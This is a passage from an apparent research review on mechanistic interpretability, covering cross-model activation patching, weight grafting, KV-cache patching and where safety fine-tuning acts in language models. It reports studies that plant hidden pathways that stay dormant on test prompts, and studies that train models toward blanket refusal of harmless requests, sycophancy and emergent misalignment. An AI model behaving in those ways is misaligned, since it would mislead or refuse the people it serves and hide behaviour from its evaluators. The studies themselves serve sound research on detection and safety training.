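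The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for telling them apart. It would also be hard to use between models, because ordinary cross-model patching copies an activation without training anything, and the base model may not normally produce activations with the property that fine-tuning added.

### Planting hidden pathways

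Methods for detecting hidden pathways are difficult to test because nobody knows which patches use them in a real model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two tasks: making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

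Each planted unit measures how far a later layer's input extends in some direction and switches on only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt reaches, so the unit stays off on every test prompt and the model's answers don't change. If a patch pushes the later layer beyond its usual range, the unit may switch on and affect the answer. They tested whether a successful patch relied on the planted units by switching the units off and checking whether the answer flipped back.

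Across 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions, the paper tested whether various scores could identify these wrong-mechanism successes. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

The obvious measure is the distance between the patched activation and the nearest ordinary ones. On the pronoun task, this measure and a similar one scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to ordinary activations than the genuine successes were. Neither scored above 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. These results partly reflect how strong they made the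 pathways. They calibrated most of them so that exceeding the usual range by one standard deviation moved the logit difference by about 3, and weaker pathways might have needed patches that were easier to detect.

Still, the result casts doubt on simple checks. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) offers one in a software library for studying reward models, which score answers during preference training. The check flags patched activations that are far from ordinary ones by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It then treats the divergence as harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if it has a large one. But we would also expect a large effect from a patch that has found the right component. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 depending on the model and task, so it isn't reliable either.

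Methods that search for a direction were especially likely to use the planted pathways. When the researchers trained DAS on models with any of the three more visible kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty helped much less when the researchers barred DAS from the directions the model really uses. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on that task still relied on the visible pathways.

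### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of values it takes on ordinary prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run but clamp each neuron to its range, so that a value above the top of the range becomes the top value. The score is

(logit difference before clamping − logit difference after clamping) / typical ordinary logit difference

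with the sign chosen so that the patched answer counts as positive, and any negative result set to 0. A high score means that the answer depended on neurons being outside their usual range. Divergence that later layers ignore gets a score of 0, as it should.

The test works well when individual neurons leave their range, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00. This is to be expected because the test checks for exactly this kind of activity, and Liu and Chen treat it as a sanity check.

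There is still no reliable test for the harder case, in which a pathway is spread over 128 neurons and each neuron stays within its ordinary range, so that only the combination is unusual. On the three larger models, the AUROC for these pathways fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A more elaborate version of the test, which first moves each layer's activations toward similar ordinary ones, did better on the two Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, at 0.73 to 0.85, but reached only 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen and 0.57 on pronouns in GPT-2.

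### How often it happens in ordinary models

Planted pathways can't be used to estimate how common hidden pathways are, so Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical ordinary logit difference. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. For patches that replaced the whole activation, the figure was 0.0% in every model and task.

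The low figures are good evidence against hidden pathways that push neurons out of range, but almost no evidence against those that keep neurons in range. When the researchers applied the same criterion to models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept them in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token. All of these interventions changed the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect the fewest problems, so patches to a single head or MLP block might have more.

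The only worrying result came from Qwen2.5-7B, when the researchers barred DAS from both the direction it would normally find and the one or four directions in which activations vary most. DAS then succeeded on only about 6% of the verb agreement examples, but about 30% of those successes were suspicious (49 of 154 in one setting and 47 of 155 in the other). On pronouns, 12% to 14% of successes were suspicious. All of these suspicious successes came from patches at the last token, where ordinary DAS produced 2 suspicious successes out of 808 and whole-activation patches produced none.

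These are only candidates, because nobody planted a pathway that could be switched off to confirm them. Clamping can also exaggerate how much an answer depends on unusual activity, since it may trigger compensation in later layers. The same kind of restricted search in Pythia-6.9B, with a single component excluded, succeeded 2,232 times without one suspicious case. Whole-activation patches within one model therefore seem to depend only rarely on out-of-range neurons, but a direction that an optimizer found after researchers ruled out the obvious ones probably warrants much more suspicion.

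Cross-model patching doesn't train a direction, so it is less likely to work through hidden pathways. But ranking 408 components by how much patching each one raises the score, as Asiaee does, is also a search. If a few patches raise the score by creating an unrealistic state, they will rank higher because of it.

### Hybrid runs

Asiaee calls a hybrid run a chimera, after the mythical animal made from parts of several others. When a researcher patches between two prompts, the same model can produce the inserted activation, though perhaps not together with the run's other activations. In a hybrid run, the base model may be unable to produce the inserted activation from any prompt. The fine-tuned model can produce it, but processes it with later layers whose weights differ from the base model's.

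A small example shows how this could mislead. Component A produces two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and y is the output.

Base model: A = (x, 0), y = a₁ + 2a₂

Fine-tuned model: A = (x, x), y = 3a₁

On the input x = 1, the base model outputs 1 and the fine-tuned model outputs 3. Patching A from the fine-tuned model into the base model gives 1 + 2 = 3, a recovery of 100%. But the hybrid gets the right answer by a route that neither model uses. The extra 2 comes from a₂, which is dormant in the base model and ignored by the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model improved because a later step now gives a₁ three times the weight.

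This is another case of a dormant pathway, but here the researcher patched the whole component. Within a single model, patching a whole component gives some protection, because if two parts of its activation always cancel, they still cancel in the donor's version. Patching between two models removes that protection, because training may have changed both what the component writes and what later layers do with it.

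Patched states should be least realistic when only some components are patched. With nothing patched, the run is just the base model, and patching every component brings the hybrid very close to the fine-tuned model. With five components patched, most of the network is responding to a mixture of activations that neither model was trained on, unless fine-tuning changed only those five, in which case the hybrid behaves exactly like the fine-tuned model.

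Model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, provides a precedent. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitched image classifiers could be accurate even when the joined layers came from very different depths. They suspected that the trained layer was finding activations that happened to give similar results, rather than reproducing those the second network's late layers normally receive.

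Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched layers within a single network, where every layer should match itself best. Stitches trained for accuracy identified the right layer only 64% of the time in one type of image classifier and 24% in another. Stitches fitted to reproduce the usual activations in the second half of the network identified it 100% of the time in both. They argue that training for accuracy pushes activations outside the range that the second half normally receives.

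A cross-model patch is probably less prone to this, because it has no trained layer to create such activations. Even so, a hybrid can still score well without using its activations in the normal way.

### Recovery above 100%

Asiaee's recoveries of 103% and 107% suggest, without proving, that the patched state is unrealistic, since a patch that only restored what fine-tuning added shouldn't beat the fine-tuned model.

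But a simpler explanation is that the components' effects add up and the patch activates nothing unusual. Suppose training changed two components, one of which raises the score by 10 while the other lowers it by 1. The total lift is 9, so patching only the first component recovers 10/9 of it, or 111%. This could easily happen with the biomedical models. The smaller one had become overconfident that the answer was yes, so leaving out some of its changes might well improve its score.

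The larger model's figures fit this explanation. Patching sixteen components recovered 5.700 nats, more than the full lift of 5.309. Patching all 408 recovered 5.322, so the other 392 patches together lowered the score by about 0.38. They may have brought back harmful changes from training or returned the network to a more normal state, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The sixteen-component result exceeds the lift by 0.391 nats, about six times the lift's standard error, so the choice of test questions alone is unlikely to explain it, though it comes from a single training run.

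Recovery above 100% is therefore a good reason to investigate, but recovery of exactly 100% doesn't rule out a problem, since the example with a₁ and a₂ had perfect recovery through the wrong route.

### Checks for cross-model patches

The reverse patch described earlier is also an easy check for unrealistic routes. In the example with a₁ and a₂, putting the base model's A into the fine-tuned model leaves the output at 3, because the fine-tuned model never used a₂. If a patch recovers everything in one direction but removes nothing in the other, it probably does not locate what training changed, unless the fine-tuned model has a backup.

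Asiaee proposes using the KL divergence to compare the hybrid's full set of next-token probabilities with the fine-tuned model's. The divergence is zero only if the two sets are identical, so this test is stricter than comparing one score. If a hybrid beats the fine-tuned model on average, the two must differ on some tokens, and the comparison would show where. But it covers only outputs, and a hybrid can match the fine-tuned model's probabilities through a mechanism that model doesn't use.

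Researchers should also test the hybrid on prompts unrelated to the task, since some hidden pathways affect the answer only in certain contexts. Asiaee defines interference as the average size of the change in the base model's score on other tasks. For a patch meant to restore refusals, ordinary harmless requests would be a natural test.

Measuring how far the patched activation is from the base model's ordinary activations is probably the least useful check. Fine-tuning may have shifted every activation, so the distance could be large even for good patches, and Liu and Chen found it a poor guide even within one model.

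The clamping test is more promising but needs adapting. It compares the patched run with ordinary runs that give the same answer, and a base model may almost never give some answers, such as refusals. The researcher could instead use the neurons' ranges over all of the base model's answers, but this may flag activity that is normal in the fine-tuned model. Allowing any value that occurs in either model would avoid that problem. It would also miss cases like a₂, whose value is ordinary in the fine-tuned model but whose effect in the base model is new.

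Given these difficulties, it would make sense to measure how well any such test works before relying on it. Researchers could extend Liu and Chen's method to do this by planting pathways in the base model that are inactive on every test prompt, patching in activations from the fine-tuned model, and counting how many successful patches depend on those pathways. Liu and Chen ran a small version of their benchmark on Qwen2.5-1.5B and its instruction-tuned counterpart and got similar results in both, but they patched within each model, not from one to the other.

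## The case for patching weights or stored context instead

Even a patch that leaves the network in a realistic state may not show what training changed. In the calendar experiment described earlier, training had altered only one MLP block, but patching layer 18, much later in the network, recovered most of the improvement because that layer carried the block's effect forward.

Some researchers therefore patch weights instead of activations. Others patch the stored context from earlier text to test whether a fine-tuned behavior comes from how the model processes the prompt or how it generates the answer.

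### Sources and relays

The earlier toy model with two components shows the difference. In the base model, A = x and B = 2A. In the fine-tuned model, A = x + 1 and B = 3A. B is the output, so on the input x = 1 the base model gives 2 and the fine-tuned model gives 6. We can patch either a component's fine-tuned activation or its fine-tuned equation, which its weights determine, into the base model.

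| Component | Output with its activation patched | Output with its weights patched |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 3 |

Patching B's activation recovers more of the lift than patching its weights because the activation also reflects the change in A. If training had changed only A, patching B's activation would still recover the whole lift, even though B would only be relaying A's change. Patching B's weights would recover nothing, because they would be the same in both models.

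Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that patching an activation overwrites everything earlier components contributed to it. The researcher therefore can't tell whether the patched component extracted new information or passed along information that was already there.

This objection applies only to some uses of activation patching. A researcher who wants to monitor a behavior while the model runs may care more about where the information passes than about which weights produced it. The objection does apply to claims that training "put" a behavior in some component, because those claims are about the behavior's source.

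### Grafting

Researchers had moved weights between models to locate skills before they did much cross-model activation patching. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, called this grafting. They gave every weight a mask value γ of 0 or 1 and built a new model with

grafted weight = γ × fine-tuned weight + (1 − γ) × pretrained weight

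They looked for a mask with very few 1s that kept the fine-tuned model's performance. They started with the weights that had changed most during training, then used gradient descent to adjust the mask for performance on the task, without training the weights any further.

In RoBERTa-base, a small language model fine-tuned to classify text, copying fewer than 8,500 fine-tuned weights, about 0.01% of the total, into the pretrained model recovered most of the fine-tuned performance. With the larger training sets, this grafted model kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned score on every task. The average score fell from 92.0 to 91.3 on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 on two-sentence tasks.

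However, keeping 95% of a fine-tuned model's score is easier than recovering 95% of its gain over the base model. On one task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 88.0% with full fine-tuning and 84.7% with the graft. That is 96% of the fine-tuned accuracy, but guessing already gives about 50%. If the base model did no better than guessing, the graft recovered about 91% of the gain, which is still impressive for so few weights.

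The weights that had moved most made poor grafts when the mask was this sparse, much as Asiaee later found for activations.

Whether a sparse graft existed also depended on how the model was trained. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained on a single task with AdamW, the more usual optimizer for language models, they found no sparse graft that worked well. They did find sparse grafts when they added a penalty on the total movement of the weights or trained on eight tasks together. These results therefore don't show that fine-tuning in general stores a skill in a few thousand weights.

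The grafted models' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely than the fine-tuned models' did. Their average calibration error on one-sentence tasks was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned models. Some grafted models also did about 5 points better on related tasks with unfamiliar kinds of text. Panigrahi and colleagues take this as a sign that the graft captures the core of the skill. These differences also mean that the graft leaves out some effects of training, including some of the overconfidence.

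Using gradient descent to choose 8,500 of roughly 85 million weights is a form of training, even though every chosen value comes from the fine-tuned model. The search could therefore find a combination that gives the right answers through a mechanism the fine-tuned model doesn't use, much as a search over directions can find a dormant pathway.

### Fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens

An ordinary graft applies to the whole text. Nief and colleagues instead switch between the two models' weights from token to token, so they can test where in a sentence the fine-tuned weights matter.

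In one experiment, four language models were fine-tuned on invented facts about pairs of actors who starred together. Each model was then given the first actor's name and tested on whether the second was among its five most likely next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token before the answer gave nearly as many correct answers as using them throughout, while using them everywhere except those positions gave almost none.

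In some models and sentences, one of the two positions was enough. The model can attach the new fact to the actor while reading the name, which the paper calls enrichment, or retrieve it just before answering, which it calls recall. Recall was much stronger in the Gemma and Llama models than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Gemma showed the same pattern more weakly after training on real articles about new films.

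To study recall more closely, they used a third model, which provides a partly matched contrast. It had learned from sentences of the same form but didn't know the facts under test. This was possible because a model trained on "A starred with B" usually fails to learn that B starred with A. The third model saw each pair in only one order, while the other fine-tuned model saw both.

Transplanting weights between these two models at the last token therefore left out most of what a model learns in training about the form of the task. In Gemma and Llama, moving only the MLP blocks and each attention block's output matrix worked nearly as well as moving the full attention and MLP blocks. The other attention weights mattered little once both models had been trained on the form of the task. When the recipient was the pretrained model instead, recall also required attention weights trained on that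 form.

Mixing weights has its own side effects. The hybrid models sometimes gave most of their probability to common tokens such as "the". Nief and colleagues suspect that the model becomes uncertain when only some of its features carry the new fact. If so, mixing weights can also create unrealistic states.

### Weight patching

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, apply the idea to one component at a time, either an attention head or a single MLP neuron. They copy the component's weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base, run the hybrid on an ordinary prompt, and measure how far it moves toward the instruction-tuned model.

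For a neuron, they replace the gate and up-projection weights, which determine how strongly the neuron responds to its input, and the down-projection weights, which determine what it writes to the residual stream. For a head, they replace the query weights, which determine what the head looks for in the text, and the output weights. They leave the key and value weights alone because several heads share them in many recent models, so replacing them for one head would alter the others.

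The main experiments use three pairs of Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks are six instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or entirely in capital letters.

Whether a model obeys such an instruction becomes clear only over a long answer, so the logit of one token is a poor score. Sun and colleagues use an internal direction instead. They run the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and average the difference between the residual streams at one position in a middle-to-late layer. If v is this average difference and z is the residual stream of model M at the same place, the score is

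F(M) = similarity between z and v

The recovery for component c then has the same form as before, averaged over prompts:

recovery(c) = (F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base)) / (F(tuned) − F(base))

This score measures whether a signal has formed, which is not quite the same as whether the model follows the instruction. Sun and colleagues tested the link between the two by adding the direction to the base model's activations, which restored much of the instruction following. They chose the six tasks because the direction worked well on those tasks. The directions for the other tasks in the benchmark were too weak to use, so the results may not extend to behaviors without a clear direction.

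### The first-order screen

The 3-billion-parameter model has about 229,000 MLP neurons, too many to patch routinely one by one. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate each component's effect from a gradient. If Δw is the change that training made to a weight w, the estimate is

score(c) = (sum of Δw × ∂F/∂w over c's weights) / (F(tuned) − F(base))

This is attribution patching applied to weights, with the gradient ∂F/∂w computed in the base model.

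For neurons, exact patching took about 25 hours on the smallest model and 20 days on the largest, while the estimate took 6 seconds and 28 seconds. But the estimate matched exact patching less closely for neurons in larger models. The two methods shared 80% of their top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model, 53% in the middle one and 49% in the largest. For heads, they shared about two thirds of the top 20 at every size.

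This matters because the paper's main conclusion is about neurons, and Sun and colleagues ran exact patching on neurons only in a limited set of cases. The overlaps are still far above chance, and they tested groups of top-ranked neurons directly by transplanting their weights, so the group results deserve more trust than any single neuron's rank.

### What the two rankings show

Sun and colleagues also ran cross-model activation patching with the same internal score. On the capital letters task, activation patching gave its highest scores to attention heads in the middle layers and to nearby neurons, while weight patching gave higher scores to neurons in early layers. The two lists of top components overlapped little in all three model sizes.

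They propose three stages to explain this. Early neurons, whose weights changed during training, start a signal that there is an instruction to follow. Heads in the middle layers gather the signal and pass it on. Later neurons turn it into particular words and formatting.

Removing a few of the middle-layer heads that activation patching ranked highly badly damaged instruction following, but transplanting those heads' weights into the base model restored little of it. Removing the early-layer neurons that weight patching ranked highly also damaged it, and transplanting their weights restored much more. Instruction following collapsed suddenly as more of these neurons were removed, although no single neuron explained the behavior.

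The hierarchy is plausible, but the comparison favors weight patching and neurons. The insertion tests transplant weights, which is also how weight patching ranks components. If the heads are relays, inserting their weights into the base model should have little effect, though patching their activations could still have a large one. The result supports the distinction between sources and relays, but it doesn't show that activation patching chose the wrong components for its own purpose.

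Heads are also at a disadvantage because the transplant leaves out their key and value weights. A head that learned to store something new in its values would look less important than it is. Sun and colleagues also matched heads and neurons by percentage, so the groups differed in size. In the smallest model, 5% of the neurons contain four times as many of the replaced weights as 5% of the heads.

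When Sun and colleagues traced which early neurons supply the top 20 heads from activation patching, on average 34% to 37% of those neurons were also top neurons under weight patching. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores multiply the same weight changes by closely related gradients, so some agreement is to be expected.

The component scores, which Sun and colleagues also use to merge specialized models, seem to capture something useful. Transplanting the top 5% of heads and neurons restored a substantial part of instruction following, and components chosen by weight patching consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching.

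### Transplanted weights still have old neighbors

Weight patching avoids one source of confusion, which is attributing to a component the effects of changes made before it. But the transplanted weights still take inputs from unchanged components and pass outputs to them. In the toy model, patching A's weights alone gains 2 and patching B's alone gains 1, while the lift is 4. The remaining point appears only when both changes are present.

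Weight patching can also miss a source completely. Suppose A writes two numbers and B is the output:

Base model: A = (x, 0), B = a₁

Fine-tuned model: A = (x, 2x), B = a₁ + a₂

After fine-tuning, component A writes a second number and component B reads it. On the input x = 1, the base model outputs 1 and the fine-tuned model outputs 3. Patching either component's fine-tuned weights alone into the base model leaves the output at 1, because the base B doesn't read the new number and the base A doesn't write it. Both components therefore score zero, even though both are sources of the change in output.

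This is a realistic possibility, because late layers depended heavily on early ones in Zhou's instruction-tuned models. Sun and colleagues also studied instruction-tuned models, so their low-scoring components may include many that work only with other changed components. Although a high score is good evidence that a component's new weights can help by themselves, a low score is much weaker evidence that training did nothing important there.

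Weight patching still assumes a matched contrast and a realistic state, although the internal direction narrows the question. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a "source" depends on which two models they compare and on the size of the pieces they replace.

### Patching the stored context

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) divide the computation by time instead of by component. They ask whether a fine-tuned behavior arises while the model processes the prompt or while it generates the answer.

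At each attention layer, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to compute a weight for each one, then takes the weighted average of their values. The earlier keys and values don't change, so the model stores them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through this cache.

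Loos and Eberle let one model process the text and then have the other generate an answer using the first model's cache. Giving the fine-tuned model's cache to the base model tests whether the cache is sufficient for the behavior. Giving the base model's cache to the fine-tuned model tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on its own. They did this with three levels of coverage:

- every prompt token except the last
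- the whole prompt
- the whole prompt and every token generated so far

The researchers trained LoRA adapters for 12 tasks on each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B. Most layers in Qwen3.5-4B keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of separate keys and values, so in those layers they copied the summary.

Four of the tasks teach conventions: answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing even harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer. Another four teach dispositions. Three of these train the model on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The fourth trains sycophancy, which here means agreeing with false claims. The last four teach capabilities: extracting shipping records in a house format, turning sentences into formal trees,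 and writing Georgian and Hungarian words phonetically.

### Four outcomes

Sufficiency and reliance can each hold or fail, so there are four possible outcomes. Both held for most conventions and dispositions. The base model showed the behavior when it used the fine-tuned cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost it when it used the base cache. This was true of German, lowercase, blanket refusal, emergent misalignment and sycophancy, and of step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models. Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time with the adapter trained on medical advice and never without it. The base model gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned cache at full coverage.

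For most of the capabilities, the fine-tuned model's cache was neither sufficient nor necessary. The base model couldn't produce the house format or the formal trees from the fine-tuned cache, and the fine-tuned model could usually still produce them from the base cache when the patch covered only the prompt. The phonetic tasks transferred in part.

In the remaining two cases, the tests gave different results. For step-by-step reasoning in Llama, the cache was sufficient but the fine-tuned model didn't rely on it. For misalignment in the Qwen models, when the patch left out the last prompt token, the fine-tuned model relied on the cache but the cache wasn't sufficient.

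The fine-tuned cache is itself a product of changed weights, so when Loos and Eberle describe the capabilities as being "in the weights", the contrast is between weights that act while the model reads the prompt and weights that act while it generates the answer. A cache patch can separate the time when an effect originates from the time when it is passed on, but it can't make that distinction between components. Each layer's cache depends on every layer before it, so the patch can't show which weights produced the important keys and values.

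The split makes sense given what the base model can already do. It can answer in German or refuse when a prompt tells it to, so the fine-tuned cache may work much like an instruction. The rules of the house format appear only in the training data, so no simple instruction supplies them. A cache may still be able to carry a skill, since Loos and Eberle point to other work in which caches trained for that purpose matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Their own result covers only what ordinary fine-tuning writes into the cache.

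They also extended the patch one token at a time and measured which model's next-token probabilities the hybrid's were closer to. Much of the shift came at a few positions, especially in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) and at the tokens that mark the start and end of each turn. For dispositions, the last prompt token mattered a great deal. These tokens are the same in every training example, so they may be an easy place to store a change that affects every answer.

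### Limits of the cache results

The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were narrow, such as blanket refusal, which is simpler than telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Patching also sometimes broke the output. When the fine-tuned model produced formal trees with the base model's cache at every token, including those it had just generated, 17% to 41% of its answers ended in repetition loops, which were rare in other settings. The model's failure in that setting is poor evidence about where the skill lies, because the patch may only have stopped it from tracking its position in the output.

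The main experiments also used LoRA at a single learning rate. Loos and Eberle retrained Qwen2.5 to answer in German at different rates and patched the cache for every prompt token except the last. With LoRA, the fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time at every rate. But the fine-tuned model's reliance on its own cache depended heavily on the rate. When given the base cache, it stopped answering in German at the default rate, but still did so 64% of the time at ten times that rate and 86% at twenty times. Blanket refusal also persisted in every answer at ten times the default rate.

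Full fine-tuning had about the same effect as LoRA at about eight times the learning rate. At the default rate, fully fine-tuned models kept 62% to 100% of their convention behaviors when given the base model's cache for the prompt, compared with 0% to 47% for LoRA. The claim that conventions depend on the cache therefore holds mainly for light training.

### Why inserting and removing a change can disagree

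Inserting a change into the base model and removing it from the fine-tuned model are the cross-model forms of denoising and noising, so the two tests can disagree for the same reasons. If only insertion has an effect, something else in the fine-tuned model substitutes for the change when it is removed, and if only removal has an effect, the change works only in combination with others.

This applies to weights as well as caches. The middle-layer heads in Sun and colleagues' experiments were not sufficient on their own, as we would expect of components that pass information along. In the experiments with invented films, the actor's name and the last token were sufficient together, and no other positions could replace them.

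The two tests are exact opposites only if removal means restoring the base version, because disabling a head altogether also removes whatever it did before training. Even then, some of the behavior can remain if the base model already shows it. Llama sometimes reasoned step by step before fine-tuning, which may partly explain why that behavior survived with the base cache.

The tests can also disagree when the parts' effects simply add together. Suppose a behavior appears whenever the combined contribution of the cache and the weights used during generation reaches 1. After light training, the cache contributes 1 and the generation weights 0.5, so the cache is both sufficient and necessary. Training that is twice as strong doubles the contributions to 2 and 1. Either one is now sufficient, so the cache is no longer necessary, although it still supplies two thirds of the total.

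This may explain much of what happened at higher learning rates. If so, the four outcomes partly measure how strongly a researcher trained the model, and a researcher who reports them for only one training run could easily mistake the strength of training for the location of the change. Repeating both tests at several learning rates would help separate the two.

Training strength doesn't explain every result. In the toy example, stronger training never makes patching the cache alone less effective. But when Loos and Eberle fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 at three times the default learning rate, the fine-tuned model almost always answered in German, while its cache made the base model do so only 21% of the time. They conclude that the behavior now arises mostly during generation. The cache may instead have changed so much that the base model can no longer use it properly. If so, the base model should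 also have trouble with the rest of the prompt, which researchers could check by asking it about details that appear only there.

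## Where safety fine-tuning acts

The cache experiments showed that blanket refusal can depend on how a fine-tuned model processes its prompt, but they did not identify which components training had changed. Studies that look for those components disagree. Since 2024, different studies have traced the effects of safety training to a small group of neurons, about 5% of neurons, small shifts in nearly all neurons, one middle layer, the early layers, or the last layer.

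Studies disagree about whether the change from safety fine-tuning is concentrated, partly because they use the word differently. It can mean that the change involves few neurons, that it lies along few directions in the residual stream, or that it appears at one depth. A change can be concentrated in one of these ways and widespread in another. The studies also compare different pairs of models, and some examine how a model loses its safety training instead of how it acquires it.

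### Toxic neurons

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early explanation of how DPO makes a model less toxic. They studied GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) and found that after DPO the model retained what it had learned about producing toxic text but bypassed it.

An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. For some neurons, this vector points toward swear words and slurs. On the usual reading of Lee and colleagues' account, DPO slightly changes the input to these neurons so that they activate less.

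Later in 2024, Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this reading in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* by comparing four pretrained models with their DPO-trained versions. In each pretrained model, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity direction to their average activations in the DPO version. An automatic classifier then rated the toxicity of the model's continuations of 1,199 prompts. The last two columns below give the share of DPO's reduction in toxicity that each patch reproduced.

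| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | 256 toxic neurons | All neurons that shifted away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO works through small shifts across all MLP neurons. DPO barely changed the vectors that neurons write (cosine similarity 0.99), while typical shifts in activation ranged from 0.66% in Llama to 16.71% in Mistral. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity, and the others contributed more.

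The last column gives the recovery from patching the neurons that contributed less after fine-tuning. Recovery above 100% is unsurprising, because the patch copies the helpful shifts and leaves out the opposing ones. The patch covers more than half of the neurons, so we can't tell from this result how few would have been enough.

Patching these 256 neurons is also a limited test of whether DPO's effect is concentrated in a few neurons. Yang and colleagues chose them for what they write to the residual stream, so the list would miss neurons that matter for other reasons. Each patched neuron also took the same average value at every token, which removed its response to context. The experiment still makes it unlikely that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of the neurons for toxic words.

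Lee and colleagues may have meant something less local. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their finding as distributed offsets that bypass the toxic neurons, which is close to what Yang and colleagues concluded.

### Five percent of neurons

The best-known evidence for concentration, also from 2024, is Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma to follow instructions, then used DPO to make them less harmful, and compared each model before and after DPO. This comparison is better matched than most because both versions had already learned to behave like an assistant.

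Chen and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations differed between the DPO version of a model and an earlier version. They then had the earlier version write answers while they replaced the top neurons' activations at every token with those from the DPO version. A separate model scored each answer for harmfulness.

Patching 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, restored over 90% of the DPO version's safety performance. The same number of random neurons, drawn from the same layers, had no effect. However, the 90% compares the patched score with the DPO score directly, without subtracting the safety that the earlier version already had. The scores that Chen and colleagues report for four sets of test prompts give these recoveries:

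| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

Recovery was at least 97% in three of the twelve cases and between 67% and 87% in the other nine. Even the lower figures are high for a twentieth of the neurons, but they leave a substantial part unrecovered, especially on prompts from sources other than the training data.

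Chen and colleagues froze the model's ordinary weights and let DPO learn only one multiplier for each MLP neuron, about 350,000 in Llama 2. Because DPO couldn't change the attention heads' weights, the result is not evidence that safety training favors MLP neurons over attention heads. The restriction may also explain why ranking neurons by their change in activation worked so well here but failed badly in Asiaee's fully fine-tuned models.

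The two results are compatible, even though Chen and colleagues call their neurons sparse and Yang and colleagues call theirs distributed. A set of 20,000 neurons is nearly eighty times as large as a set of 256. A few hundred neurons could be far too few to reproduce the effect of DPO even if a few percent of all neurons reproduce most of it.

Chen and colleagues found that the 20,000 neurons overlap heavily with the neurons that matter most for helpfulness, so they don't seem to be reserved for safety. Safety training and helpfulness training require different activations from the same neurons, which may be why making a model safer can make it less helpful.

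*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) applies stricter tests to ten models that process both images and text. It compares each candidate neuron with 300 control neurons from similar layers and corrects for the number of neurons tested. It also repeats the search after finding a first set, to catch backup neurons. But each patch replaces activations within one model, so the method identifies neurons that refusal depends on, whether or not safety training changed them.

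### Directions and subspaces

Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal in many chat models. Many components can contribute to the same direction, so this finding doesn't establish that safety training makes a small, local change, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of one. If 400 components each add a little along the same direction, the change is one-dimensional but spread across all of them.

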